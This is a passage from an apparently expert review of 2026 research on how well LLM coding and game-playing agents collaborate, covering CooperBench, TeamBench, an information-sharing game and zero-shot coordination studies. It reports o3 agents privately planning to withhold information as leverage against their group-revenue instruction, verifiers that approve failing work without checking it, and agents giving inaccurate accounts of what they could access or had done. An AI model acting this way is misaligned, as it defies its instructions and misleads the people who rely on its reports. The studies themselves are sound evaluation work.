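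Most of the failures are related to agents working in separate workspaces. If an agent claims to have added a check, its partner can't see the file and so can't contradict the claim. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this worse, because models learn to look for evidence of what users tell them, but an agent in a separate workspace has to take its partner's claims on trust. They didn't test this hypothesis. They also suggest remedies that don't require trust, such as pasting the exact line of code into the message.

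### What the agents had already been told

Khatua and colleagues write that optimising the prompt brought "only marginal improvements" and that most errors come from poor coordination rather than the prompt's wording. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from the university institute that partly funded the work, goes further and reports that the researchers believe better prompting won't solve the problem and that models need training in collaboration.

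The published evidence for this is thin. In an appendix, the researchers describe starting from a basic prompt, reading through the failures and adding an instruction for each common type. Early agents tended to treat coordination as optional and often started coding before they contacted their partner, so the researchers added an explanation that software would merge the agents' branches (their separate lines of changes). Because agents sent vague messages, the researchers told them to give exact files and line ranges. Some agents left comments in the code to mark where their partner should insert something, but the comments caused conflicts, so the researchers banned them. They also required agents to send a final status update.

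The appendix gives no success rate for the basic prompt or any intermediate one, and it doesn't name the models used to develop the prompts. It does report that several changes worked. For example, most agents began to coordinate during planning, and overlapping edits became less common. But all the published results come from the final prompt, so readers can't check how marginal the improvements were.

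It also means that the agents got their scores of about 25% with help. CooperBench's prompt gives more help than general advice but less than a written protocol. Even telling an agent that it has a partner is a form of help. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies the common situation in which several programmers each delegate work to their own agent, and the agents may not know about each other.

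Almost all of the prompt's advice is about where to edit. It tells agents to avoid merge conflicts, divide files into separate line ranges and coordinate "line-by-line", and the agents got fairly good at that. It doesn't tell them to agree on names, default values or behaviour, which the researchers say the pairs failed to do. The results therefore can't rule out that a better prompt would fix this failure. The obvious experiment is to add one sentence asking each agent to send its partner the exact name, default and purpose of anything the partner's code will touch, and see how many more pairs succeed.

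Some pairs did coordinate well. In successful runs, Khatua and colleagues found that some agents divided up roles and confirmed the division with each other, some split a file between them, and some offered a partner two fully worked-out options. The researchers describe these behaviours as neither prompted nor scaffolded. This is wrong for file splitting, which the prompt explicitly requires, but the mutual confirmation and the worked-out options do go beyond the prompt.

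The behaviours were rare, but Khatua and colleagues conclude that "the underlying capability exists" and that the challenge is to make it reliable. This claim is more moderate than their opening hypothesis that current agents lack the capabilities, and it fits the evidence better.

### What changes when agents can see each other's code

An agent working alone on both features can run the complete program, see that something has broken, and fix it. In CooperBench's original set-up, neither partner sees the merged program. This gives the solo agent an advantage that has little to do with social skill, so some of the performance gap may come from the workspace.

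Khatua and colleagues added a human comparison to the COLM version. Under the same constraints on coordination, pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks and agents solved 3 out of 10, so separate workspaces evidently don't make the tasks impossible. The comparison doesn't show how well agents would do in a better workspace, but the benchmark's maintainers have since tried giving them one.

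CooperBench (2026) compared several arrangements of agents on a subset of 50 tasks and ran most of them on the full set. The agents used GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, in Codex, the company's coding harness. In the "shared git" arrangement, agents can download and merge each other's changes. In the "lead and member" arrangement, one agent combines the work, and both share a folder and a task list.

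| Arrangement (GPT-5.5 in Codex) | 50 tasks | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Two partners, messages only | 27% | not run |
| One agent alone | 51% | 56% |
| Two partners, shared git | 56% | 51% |
| Lead and member | 62% | 61% |
| Lead and member, without a formal request procedure | 70% | 62% |

When two copies of GPT-5.5 could only exchange messages, they still succeeded about half as often as one copy working alone. Sharing git removed most of that loss. In two other runs on the same 50 tasks, single agents solved 54% and pairs with shared git solved 50%, a gap smaller than the noise, which the maintainers put at about 7 points in either direction for 50 tasks. On the full set, the pairs were 5 points behind. They were slightly faster, with a median time of 3 minutes 26 seconds against 3 minutes 50 seconds, but the solo runs were on busier machines.

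The harness mattered too. In mini-SWE-agent, a simpler one, GPT-5.5 scored 56% alone and only 42% with a partner and shared git.

Agents that have their partner's code can still fail if they don't merge it. In *docs*, a log of changes to the benchmark's software, the contributor ProKil (2026) describes one task in which both Codex agents downloaded their partner's work but neither merged it, and both features failed. ProKil then rewrote the prompt with a heading that stated merging was required, followed by the exact commands. On the next attempt both agents merged, and the code passed 33 of 34 tests. On another attempt the agents submitted identical files after merging, which the scoring program wrongly counted as a failure until ProKil fixed it.

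That is one task, tried a few times, but it shows that wording can make a difference. If the larger experiments kept the new wording, as the order of the changes suggests, then the shared-git results come from better guidance as well as a better workspace. But rewording doesn't always help. The maintainers tried a series of changes to the team's instructions and software in mini-SWE-agent. With the eight comparable changes, success rates stayed between 52% and 60%, about the spread expected from chance.

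The maintainers removed components of the lead-and-member arrangement one at a time. Without the shared folder, success on the 50 tasks fell from 31 to 15, and without the task list it fell to 20. Removing the formal procedure for sending and answering requests did not lower success. The useful components were evidently the ones that let agents see each other's work and who was doing what.

The lead-and-member result is less clearly a success for collaboration. The member typically finished in about two minutes. The lead then worked for about two more, pulling in the member's code, testing it and making it fit. To some extent this is one agent finishing the whole job with a head start from a helper. A fairer solo baseline would give the single agent a second phase of the same length to test and repair its work, but the maintainers didn't include one.

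Even with shared code, agents had trouble combining their work. In 72% of the shared-git failures on the full set, the merged program was too broken to run any tests. The main group of failures in mini-SWE-agent more closely resembled the Jinja case. Git merged the changes without a conflict, but the agents had, for example, each written their own version of the same helper function.

*Relic* (2026), which introduces a system for organising teams of agents, has the clearest comparison with a single model. On 47 task pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 alone. Two copies of it solved 13 in the benchmark's standard peer arrangement and 28 with Relic's organisation, which had no permanent lead. The collaboration gap, which was half the solo score in the standard arrangement, disappeared under Relic.

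The same paper excludes broken tasks from its full comparison, which leaves 469 of the 652. On those, the shared-git partners score 59.1%, the best lead-and-member team 74.4% and Relic 79.1%. If more than a quarter of CooperBench is faulty, all the raw success rates are too low. The faulty tasks wouldn't by themselves explain a gap between solo and paired agents, since both attempted them.

Agents can also work without separate copies. In *AgentRoom* (2026), two agents edit the same live files, claim a file before changing it and post updates to a common log. This arrangement performed best of the six tested, while agents who worked in parallel and merged afterwards did worse than one agent alone. An attempt to separate the effect of the shared files from that of the coordination tools had only seven runs and was inconclusive.

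### Teams with enforced roles

CooperBench gives both partners the same kind of job. Many commercial systems instead assign agents different roles, but usually only by describing them in the prompt, so nothing stops one agent from doing another's work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the operating system to enforce the roles. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit anything. An executor writes the code but sees only a short brief. A verifier compares the requirements with the executor's evidence and approves or rejects the result. The agents therefore have to pass vital information to one another, while the solo agent can read and edit everything.

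They tested 13 models on 90 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest in both conditions, with 37.8% as a team and 35.6% alone, a difference of two tasks. Several models with lower solo scores did much better in teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 17 and GPT-5.4 gained 16. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B lost around 5 points each. The weakest models, from the Qwen 3 family and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, also got worse, mainly because they made tool-calling errors or ran out of room for text.

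So a team isn't always worse than one agent, even when the agents can't see everything. But the roles are substantial scaffolding. Kim and colleagues decided who plans, who writes and who checks, which is much of what the CooperBench pairs had to work out for themselves.

The team's value also varied by task. In a larger experiment with Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks, teams beat single agents by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where single agents had scored lowest, and trailed by 7 to 10 points on tasks where single agents had done better. On average there was no significant difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a lone agent struggles. Some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference, because scores that were low partly by chance tend to rise on any second attempt. Running the single agents again and comparing their new scores with their old ones in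 the same way would show how much of the 15.7 points is due to chance.

When the verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time. Removing the verifier from the Gemini 3 Flash team raised its average score by 5.5 points. Although the verifiers could check the work, some approved it without looking at the evidence, and others just repeated the executor's claim to have finished. This counts against the idea that agents fail as partners because training has made them too suspicious.

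Information also got lost between the planner and the executor. About 79% of the key terms from the requirements appeared in what the planner sent, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The real loss is probably smaller, because an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words. The loss still looks a lot like the most common failure in CooperBench, in which one agent explains its work and its partner doesn't take it into account.

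Kim and colleagues also compared enforced roles with roles that existed only in the prompt. Success rates were statistically indistinguishable, but verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times under prompted roles and 72 times under enforced ones. A team with prompted roles may therefore score well even though one agent is doing another's job. The same concern applies to the lead agents in CooperBench.

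### One model organised in ten ways

In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how the way a team is organised affects its results. They gave teams of agents ten web projects to build from scratch and organised the teams in ten different ways, keeping the project, model and grading the same for each comparison. Teams had up to three rounds, with detailed feedback from an automatic grader between rounds.

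Changing only how the agents were organised could shift a score by more than 30 points out of 100. On an instant-messaging app, DeepSeek v4 Pro reached 90 when the agents worked as a pipeline, passing the work from an architect to a backend programmer, then a frontend programmer, then a tester. It reached only 43 when the agents reviewed each other's contributions, as in an open-source project. GPT-5.5's best scores varied much less, from 86 to 96 across all ten arrangements. Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 72 to 97.

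Ren and colleagues report that pipelines generally gave the highest quality in the least time and that close supervision by a managing agent did harm. In one exception, Claude Opus 4.8 got its second-best score on the messaging app with a project manager in charge. Each of these scores seems to come from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The pipeline also requires the least collaboration of the ten arrangements. Ren and colleagues call it almost serial. One agent finishes its part before the next begins, so no agent has to predict what a partner is writing at the same time, which many CooperBench pairs failed to do. None of the ten arrangements was a single agent, so the study doesn't show whether even the best pipeline did better than one agent would have.

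## Can a test tell agents that cannot collaborate from agents that do not?

When a CooperBench agent asked its partner a question and got no reply, the log didn't show why. The partner may have lost track of the question, or it may not have been inclined to answer. Yadav and colleagues designed an experiment to tell such cases apart. They let agents help at no disadvantage to themselves, then had software take over one half of the exchange at a time. In a summary for general readers of the version published at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, they describe two separate problems, models that are unwilling to help and models that are unable to act, with a different fix for each.

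### Ten agents with nothing to lose by sharing

Ten agents running on the same model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. Each starts with its own ten of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Every agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four pieces drawn at random. An agent almost never holds all four at the start, so it has to get most of them from others. Once it has all four, it can submit the task to earn $10,000, and a new task replaces it.

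A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can send any number of requests, pieces and finished tasks, and it keeps a copy of any piece it sends. It can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the task, but the agent that submits the task bears the loss, not the sender.

Yadav and colleagues built the experiment around what they call the "instruction–utility gap", the difference between the instruction to maximise the group's revenue and what an agent earns for itself. Suppose agent 3 holds the last piece that agent 1 needs for a task. If agent 3 sends it, agent 1's revenue and the total for all ten agents both rise by $10,000, while agent 3's revenue stays the same. An agent that follows the instruction should send the piece, while an agent that maximises only its own revenue has no reason to send it or withhold it. Selfishness is therefore not enough to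 explain a failure to cooperate, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other.

However, this indifference holds only for a single exchange. Over 20 rounds, partners can return favours or stop replying, so even a selfish agent might gain from being helpful, or hope to gain by haggling. Speaking of a model's payoff is also questionable, because the model never receives any money. *R*₃ is a score, and it competes with the instruction only if the model treats that score as its own interest.

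### How much a perfect team would get done

To see how well a team could do, Yadav and colleagues wrote a program that follows a simple policy: ask every listed holder for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent asks in one round and submits in the next, so a pair of tasks takes two rounds and a 20-round game has time for ten such cycles. That gives

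10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 cycles = 200 tasks.

The program completed 204 tasks on average. It slightly exceeded the estimate because copies spread during the game, so agents sometimes already held part of what a new task needed. Yadav and colleagues treat 204 as the ceiling and report the models' results as shares of it.

The rules would allow much more. Sending is free and unlimited, so every agent could send all ten of its pieces to everyone in round 1. Each agent would then hold all 100 pieces from round 2 onwards and could submit two tasks a round, so the ten agents could submit 10 × 2 × 19 = 380 tasks over the remaining 19 rounds. The best model averaged 161. Yadav and colleagues don't consider this policy, and the prompt presents sending as a response to a request. The shares below are therefore relative to a good team that helps on request, which doesn't affect the comparison between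 models.

### Automating one side of the exchange

No agent can finish a task alone in this game, so there can be no solo baseline. Yadav and colleagues instead compared the ordinary game with two partly automated versions:

- **Requests automated.** Every round, software asks the listed holders for each piece that each agent lacks. The agents decide whether to answer, and they still submit their own tasks. Yadav and colleagues take a low score as evidence of withholding.
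- **Answers automated.** Software answers every request truthfully. The agents have to ask for the right pieces and submit the results, so a low score indicates a lack of skill at those two jobs.

They ran each of eight models five times in each version. The table gives the tasks completed as a share of the 204-task ceiling.

| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
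| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash is the clearest case. Its agents did well when software made their requests for them, but badly when they had to make their own, even though every request was guaranteed an answer. They evidently shared readily but were poor at asking or submitting. o3 showed the opposite pattern: its agents nearly reached the ceiling when answers were guaranteed, so they could ask and submit, but automating their requests didn't help. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both versions.

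Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly because they don't share. That explanation is reasonable for o3 but fits the other two models' results less well.

### Why did automation make two models worse?

In the baseline, o3-mini's agents had to do all the asking and answering themselves, and they reached half the ceiling, so they must have shared enough information to get that far. If software then took over the asking and nothing else changed, they should have done at least as well. Instead, their output fell by two thirds, and GPT-5-mini's fell by half. The automation must therefore have changed how the agents behaved, rather than simply exposing a reluctance that was already there. Yadav and colleagues don't discuss why their behavior changed.

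Automation may have given the agents more requests to deal with. Each agent's two tasks are missing about seven pieces in total at the start, so the software sends about seven requests per agent in the first round and repeats any that go unanswered. In the baseline, o3-mini's agents each sent only about two messages per round, counting both requests and answers. An agent that can handle a few requests may overlook some in a long list.

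The submission rates support this explanation. o3-mini's agents submitted 95% of the tasks they had all the pieces for in the baseline and 100% when answers were automatic, but only 61% when requests were automatic. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 95% to 71%. Submitting a finished task earns the agent money, so unwillingness to help others can't explain a failure to submit. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall in the automatic-request version to agents that withhold, delay or alter information, but much of it came from agents not submitting tasks that were ready. Unsubmitted tasks don't explain the whole shortfall, because o3-mini would still have reached only about 28% of the ceiling if it had submitted every ready task.

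o3-mini's agents also answered fewer requests, 76.5% compared with 94.6% in the baseline. That difference matters more than it seems to, because a task needs four pieces and one refusal can block it. If each piece arrives with probability 0.946, all four arrive 80% of the time. At 0.765, they arrive 34% of the time. This is a rough calculation, since a late answer or a second holder can still rescue a task. But GPT-5-mini's agents answered *more* requests under automation, 65% instead of 45%, and still completed half as many tasks. Withholding can't account for that.

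These response rates are less dependable than the task counts. GPT-5-mini's was 74% even when software answered everything, perhaps because the game ignores duplicate answers, so a rate below 100% doesn't necessarily mean an agent withheld information. An appendix table also lists o3-mini's response rate in the ordinary 20-round game as 70.5% instead of 94.6%, with no explanation for the difference.

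The appendix has further evidence about load. GPT-5-mini reached about 66% of the ceiling in a 10-round game, but only 39% in games of 20 and 30 rounds. Agents had the same reasons to share in all three, so it would be odd to call the model simply unwilling. The record of messages, actions and thoughts in each agent's prompt does grow with the number of rounds. But longer games don't always lower performance, since DeepSeek-R1 did worse over 20 rounds than over 10 and then recovered over 30.

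Yadav and colleagues also doubled the number of agents to 20 and report that nearly every model became much less efficient at submitting finished work, but their figures don't support this. For all eight models, the 20-agent "efficiency" equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, which is a different quantity from the 10-agent figure beside it. Each 20-agent response rate is also 85% of the 10-agent rate after rounding, which is very unlikely for separate measurements. By task count, o3-mini did almost as well with 20 agents (47% of the ceiling) as with 10 (50%). Even with sound figures, the test wouldn't settle whether agents struggle under load, because there were twice as many agents to answer twice as many requests.

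The automated requests may also have been worded differently from the ones agents write. In a sample of game messages published by Yadav and colleagues, agents often attach an offer to a request or mention a piece they could give in return. An agent might answer a colleague who offers a swap but ignore a system request that offers nothing. Such an agent would be a conditional cooperator, neither unwilling nor incapable. Replaying requests that agents wrote in earlier games, at the same rate as the automated ones, would show whether the number of requests or their wording was responsible.

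### A protocol, a bonus and a hidden scoreboard

If a model is unwilling to share, a reason to share should help it more than instructions do. Yadav and colleagues tested this with three changes to the ordinary game. The first put the perfect team's policy into the prompt as a three-line protocol. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid the scoreboard of every agent's revenue, in case it encouraged the agents to compete.

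Yadav and colleagues report the results as changes relative to each model's baseline, which can mislead when the baseline is low. For example, hiding the scoreboard improved GPT-4.1-mini's performance by 114%, but only from 6% to 12% of the ceiling. The table converts the results into shares of the ceiling.

| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
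| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

o3 went from 34.4 tasks to 62.8 with the protocol, an increase of 83%, and to 100 with the bonus, an increase of 191%. In shares of the ceiling, that is a rise from 16.9% to about 31% and about 49%. The bonus helped it much more, as one would expect of a model that could share but didn't.

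Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols fix a lack of skill while bonuses fix a lack of cooperation, but the other models fit this conclusion less well. They classed GPT-5-mini as unwilling, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, and their discussion of the protocol lists it among the models limited by competence. o3-mini, also classed as unwilling, gained slightly more from the protocol too. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had the most trouble with asking and submitting, were still far below the ceiling after receiving instructions for exactly those jobs.

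A protocol can affect a model's willingness to collaborate as well as its skill. The instruction "Send information to agents who requested it" turns a general goal into a specific duty, and a model that was inclined to bargain may obey instead. An improvement with the protocol is therefore weak evidence about whether the model lacked skill or willingness.

The bonus is also ambiguous, because agents learn from its announcement that the company wants them to share. If the payment counts towards the system's overall revenue, even an agent that follows the original instruction has a new reason to share. A fairer comparison would include a version with equally long praise for sharing but no payment.

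In the baseline, o3's agents submitted only 45% of the tasks they had the pieces for. They submitted 34 tasks per game, so they must have had the pieces for about 77. With the protocol, they submitted 63 of about 86, and with the bonus, 100 of about 129. The protocol therefore worked mostly by getting the agents to submit tasks they could already have submitted, while the bonus also got them to share considerably more information.

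By these estimates, o3 would have reached about 38% of the ceiling in the baseline, instead of 17%, if it had submitted everything it could. Withholding was therefore only part of its problem. It isn't clear why its agents left finished tasks unsubmitted, since they submitted every one when software supplied the answers. The prompt includes a warning that agents can alter values and that this reduces revenue, so perhaps o3's agents held tasks back because they didn't trust the values they had received.

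Hiding the scoreboard gives the least clear result of the three, because Yadav and colleagues also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its earlier thoughts. The gains for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could come from less competition or from a shorter prompt. The shorter prompt explanation would fit the idea that these models had too much to keep track of.

### Bargaining in the agents' private thoughts

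Each agent also wrote a "private thoughts" entry every round, which the others couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such language in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent, for example, planned to keep a piece as "a great bargaining chip". o3 also used market terms such as "trade" and "bargaining position" about 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with fewer than one for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

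This is consistent with o3's scores, and its writing about leverage is probably related to how little it shared. But Yadav and colleagues go further and argue that the thoughts confirm deliberate choices by the models they classed as unwilling. For o3-mini, which completed just 27 tasks on average in these games, the search found withholding or leverage language in only 0.1% of entries, so the notes offer little evidence that a strategy held it back.

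Yadav and colleagues describe the thoughts as reasoning that comes before the agent chooses its actions, but the format in the prompt puts the actions first. A language model writes its output in order, so a thought may explain a choice the model has already written down. The thoughts can still affect later rounds, when the agent sees them again. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that models may rationalise their choices, but consider the patterns too consistent to dismiss. The search is also crude, because it counts every use of the word "leverage", including harmless ones such as a plan to "leverage" some data to finish a task.

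The prompt puts the agents in a company, shows a dollar figure for each of them, and attaches a number called a "value" to every piece of information. The number is only content the agents have to pass on unaltered, but it looks like a price. The piece that o3 wanted to keep as a bargaining chip had a value of 100. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless write that the environment has no financial framing, which is why they find the bargaining surprising.

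Another of o3's notes suggests a more basic misunderstanding: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." An agent keeps every piece it sends, so o3 didn't need to wait in order to retain anything. But the prompt's list of instructions uses the word "transfer" and doesn't include the fact that the sender keeps a copy. An attentive agent could have worked this out, because pieces it had sent stayed on its own list. An agent that hadn't noticed would think it lost each piece it sent, and bargaining would then be sensible.

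This possibility is easy to test by adding the sentence "You keep a copy of everything you send" to the prompt and running o3 again. If o3 started to share freely, that would mean it had failed because it didn't understand the rules. If it kept bargaining, the case that it was unwilling to collaborate would be much stronger.

### Recording each step instead of automating it

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the models of late 2026. Some newer studies address the same question by recording each step of an exchange to see where it fails. Unlike automation, this does not change the conditions the agents work in.

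*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), by Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, distinguishes between writing information to a shared memory, discovering what others have written there, and reading it. Agents that saw another agent's entry in a list almost always read the entry, in 213 of 215 cases in one version of the software and 280 of 286 in another. So when information failed to get across, it was usually because nobody had written it or the other agent hadn't found it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method for help that does require the helper to give something up. It measures separately whether an agent acquires information for its partner, passes it on, and has it used by the partner.

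*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer test of free sharing. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of measurements. In the main test, all five unknowingly had the same functions, so each could have gained a great deal from the others' data. The prompt mentioned a message board but included no instruction to use it, and each agent's goal was its own score.

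Among OpenAI's models, the average number of messages per game ranged from zero for GPT-6 Luna to about 35 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also posted nothing. Unlike o3, these models had no instructions to cooperate for the group's benefit, so their silence doesn't mean the same thing as o3's. It also doesn't show that they couldn't have used the board if asked.

In another version, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and left a note in a shared folder, in which a fictitious agent asked the others for their data. Of 150 GPT-6 Luna agents, 149 came across the note and none replied, so missing the request doesn't explain their silence. Some agents running on Claude Fable 5.1 explained in their reasoning that the request was irrelevant to their assignment or might not be trustworthy. These agents refused, but a developer might well want an agent to be wary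 of an unexplained note. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra planned to share its measurements and then finished without doing it. It was willing to share and, as far as anyone can tell, able to, so a test that classified agents only as unwilling or unable would have misclassified it.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and each held private documents or tools. The agents ran on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent in charge of a task often contacted none of its peers, even when it had a directory of them. Whether it contacted them depended mainly on whether the task named the documents they held. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was the agent in charge, not the responsiveness of its peers.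 In that respect, the failures look more like Gemini-2.5-Flash's difficulty with asking than o3's reluctance to share. The results do not show how common each kind of failure is.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that agents' reports about themselves can be wrong. One agent told its peers that it couldn't access the web because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched the pages with a short script. Lead agents sometimes wrote in their final reports that documents were "not provided" when a peer they had never contacted had them. From the conversation alone, the first agent would seem unable to help and the lead agents might seem dishonest. The researchers could correct both impressions only because they had logs of what each agent had done and what it could have accessed.

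## Do the newest models collaborate without being told how?

The best evidence that newer models can work with unfamiliar partners comes from cooperative games. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported that the strongest models could write programs that cooperated well with such partners in Hanabi and two other games. An earlier study involving two of the same researchers found that language models failed at much simpler games. The models improved between the two studies, but the conditions they worked under also changed.

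### Why a high score can hide a private convention

Researchers report two kinds of score for these games. A self-play score is what a program gets with a copy of itself as its partner. A cross-play score is what it gets with a partner from a separate run or a different maker.

A program can score far higher with a copy of itself than with a separately trained partner, as happens in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen for two cooks. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In a layout called Test-time Wide, only one cook can see which dish to make, and the other has to work it out from what the first one does. Programs from standard self-play training score 194 on this layout with a copy, equivalent to almost ten more correct dishes than wrong ones. When the two cooks come from separate runs of that training, they average −30. Standing on the left may have come to mean the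 first recipe in one run and the second in another, and training only with a copy gives a cook no evidence that its reading is arbitrary.

Cross-play between runs of a single method can also miss the problem, because all the runs may share a habit that outsiders lack. One training method rewards programs for keeping their choices varied. In Hanabi, its programs average 24.48 out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves and 24.43 when paired with programs from other runs, but 4.41 when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot.

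### A light bulb with two meanings

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on very small games, each built around a single difficulty. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side without penalty, leave it off, remove the wall for a 5-point penalty, or end the game for a 1-point reward. Bob then either guesses the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or gives up, which earns them half a point.

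A lit bulb could mean either animal, and the players can't agree on a meaning beforehand. If Bob guesses and reads the light correctly with probability *p*, signalling earns the pair an average of

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only if *p* is above 0.75. With a stranger, *p* is probably closer to 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall.

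Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote programs for this game in a single pass, without running them. The prompt explained that the programs would meet independent partners and asked for high cross-play scores. The programs averaged 9.75 with copies of themselves and −0.51 with other models' programs. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with each other, even when it had written them separately, but −1.63 with other models' programs.

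Many of the programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they matched the cat to a lit bulb. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched the cat to an unlit one. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Models that chose their moves live, without writing a program, had similar trouble. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that "there is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that signalling was risky, then chose a lit bulb to mean the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called a lit bulb for the dog the natural convention. Some models lit the bulb whichever animal they saw, which gave Bob no information. But in another game, where one player shows a card to hint at which card the other should pick, live agents did about as well as people.

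Hayler and colleagues largely solved Cat & Dog by giving the models a short principle, which was to check whether a plan relied on a convention that an equally good one could replace, and to avoid the plan if it did. The average score of the models' programs when paired with other models' programs rose from −0.51 to 4.46. In live games among four models, all 16 pairings of models as Alice and Bob scored exactly 5. Worked examples of good play in other games helped much less.

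The same principle lowered scores in a ten-round game related to Cat & Dog. Partners in this game have time to build up a shared code, but advice that stops them from assuming a code can also stop them from developing one. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points without the principle. With it, they took the safe option in every round and averaged 50. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 95.8 to 50.

### Two hours in an ordinary coding harness

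Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them work as programmers normally do, with up to two hours per program and the standard coding harness from each model's developer. The models got the rules of the game, a template and a way to run test games, but they had no internet access and could not see the game's source code. They could test a draft with copies of itself or with practice partners they wrote, but not with programs from other runs. Every run began in a fresh workspace with differently worded instructions, and the model took no part once its program started to play.

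The table gives cross-play scores between programs that the same model wrote in separate runs. The column for earlier methods gives the best score among those the researchers compared.

| Game and setting | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Overcooked, Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
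| Overcooked, Grounded Simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Overcooked, Grounded Ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Overcooked, Test-time Simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Overcooked, Test-time Wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
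| Hanabi | 24.4 | 18.7 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.5 |

On Test-time Wide, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 231 when paired with copies of themselves and 218 when paired with each other. With standard training, the same change lowers the score from 194 to −30. Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 to 120, so private conventions haven't disappeared.

Yokai is a cooperative card game in which players try to group face-down cards and can learn something from how a partner moves them. With nine cards and imperfect memory, pairs of people averaged 5.7 over only 25 games, below Fable's 6.9 and GPT-6 Astra's 6.5. The programs could also store whatever they had seen, while people presumably had to remember it, so the comparison measures memory as well as coordination.

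Hanabi is the exception in the table. The best earlier methods train over an enormous number of games and track long histories of play, which Chirra and colleagues think is hard to program by hand.

Programs written by different models also worked together. In every Overcooked and Yokai setting, mixed pairs did better than the best earlier method did across its own runs, and GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 tended to be the strongest pair. This matters because Gemini 3 Pro's perfect score in Cat & Dog showed that separate programs by one model can follow the same convention even when nobody else uses it.

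### How the programs adapt to a partner

The Test-time layouts are hard because neither cook can know in advance how the other will signal. Some of the programs change their signals during the game to deal with this.

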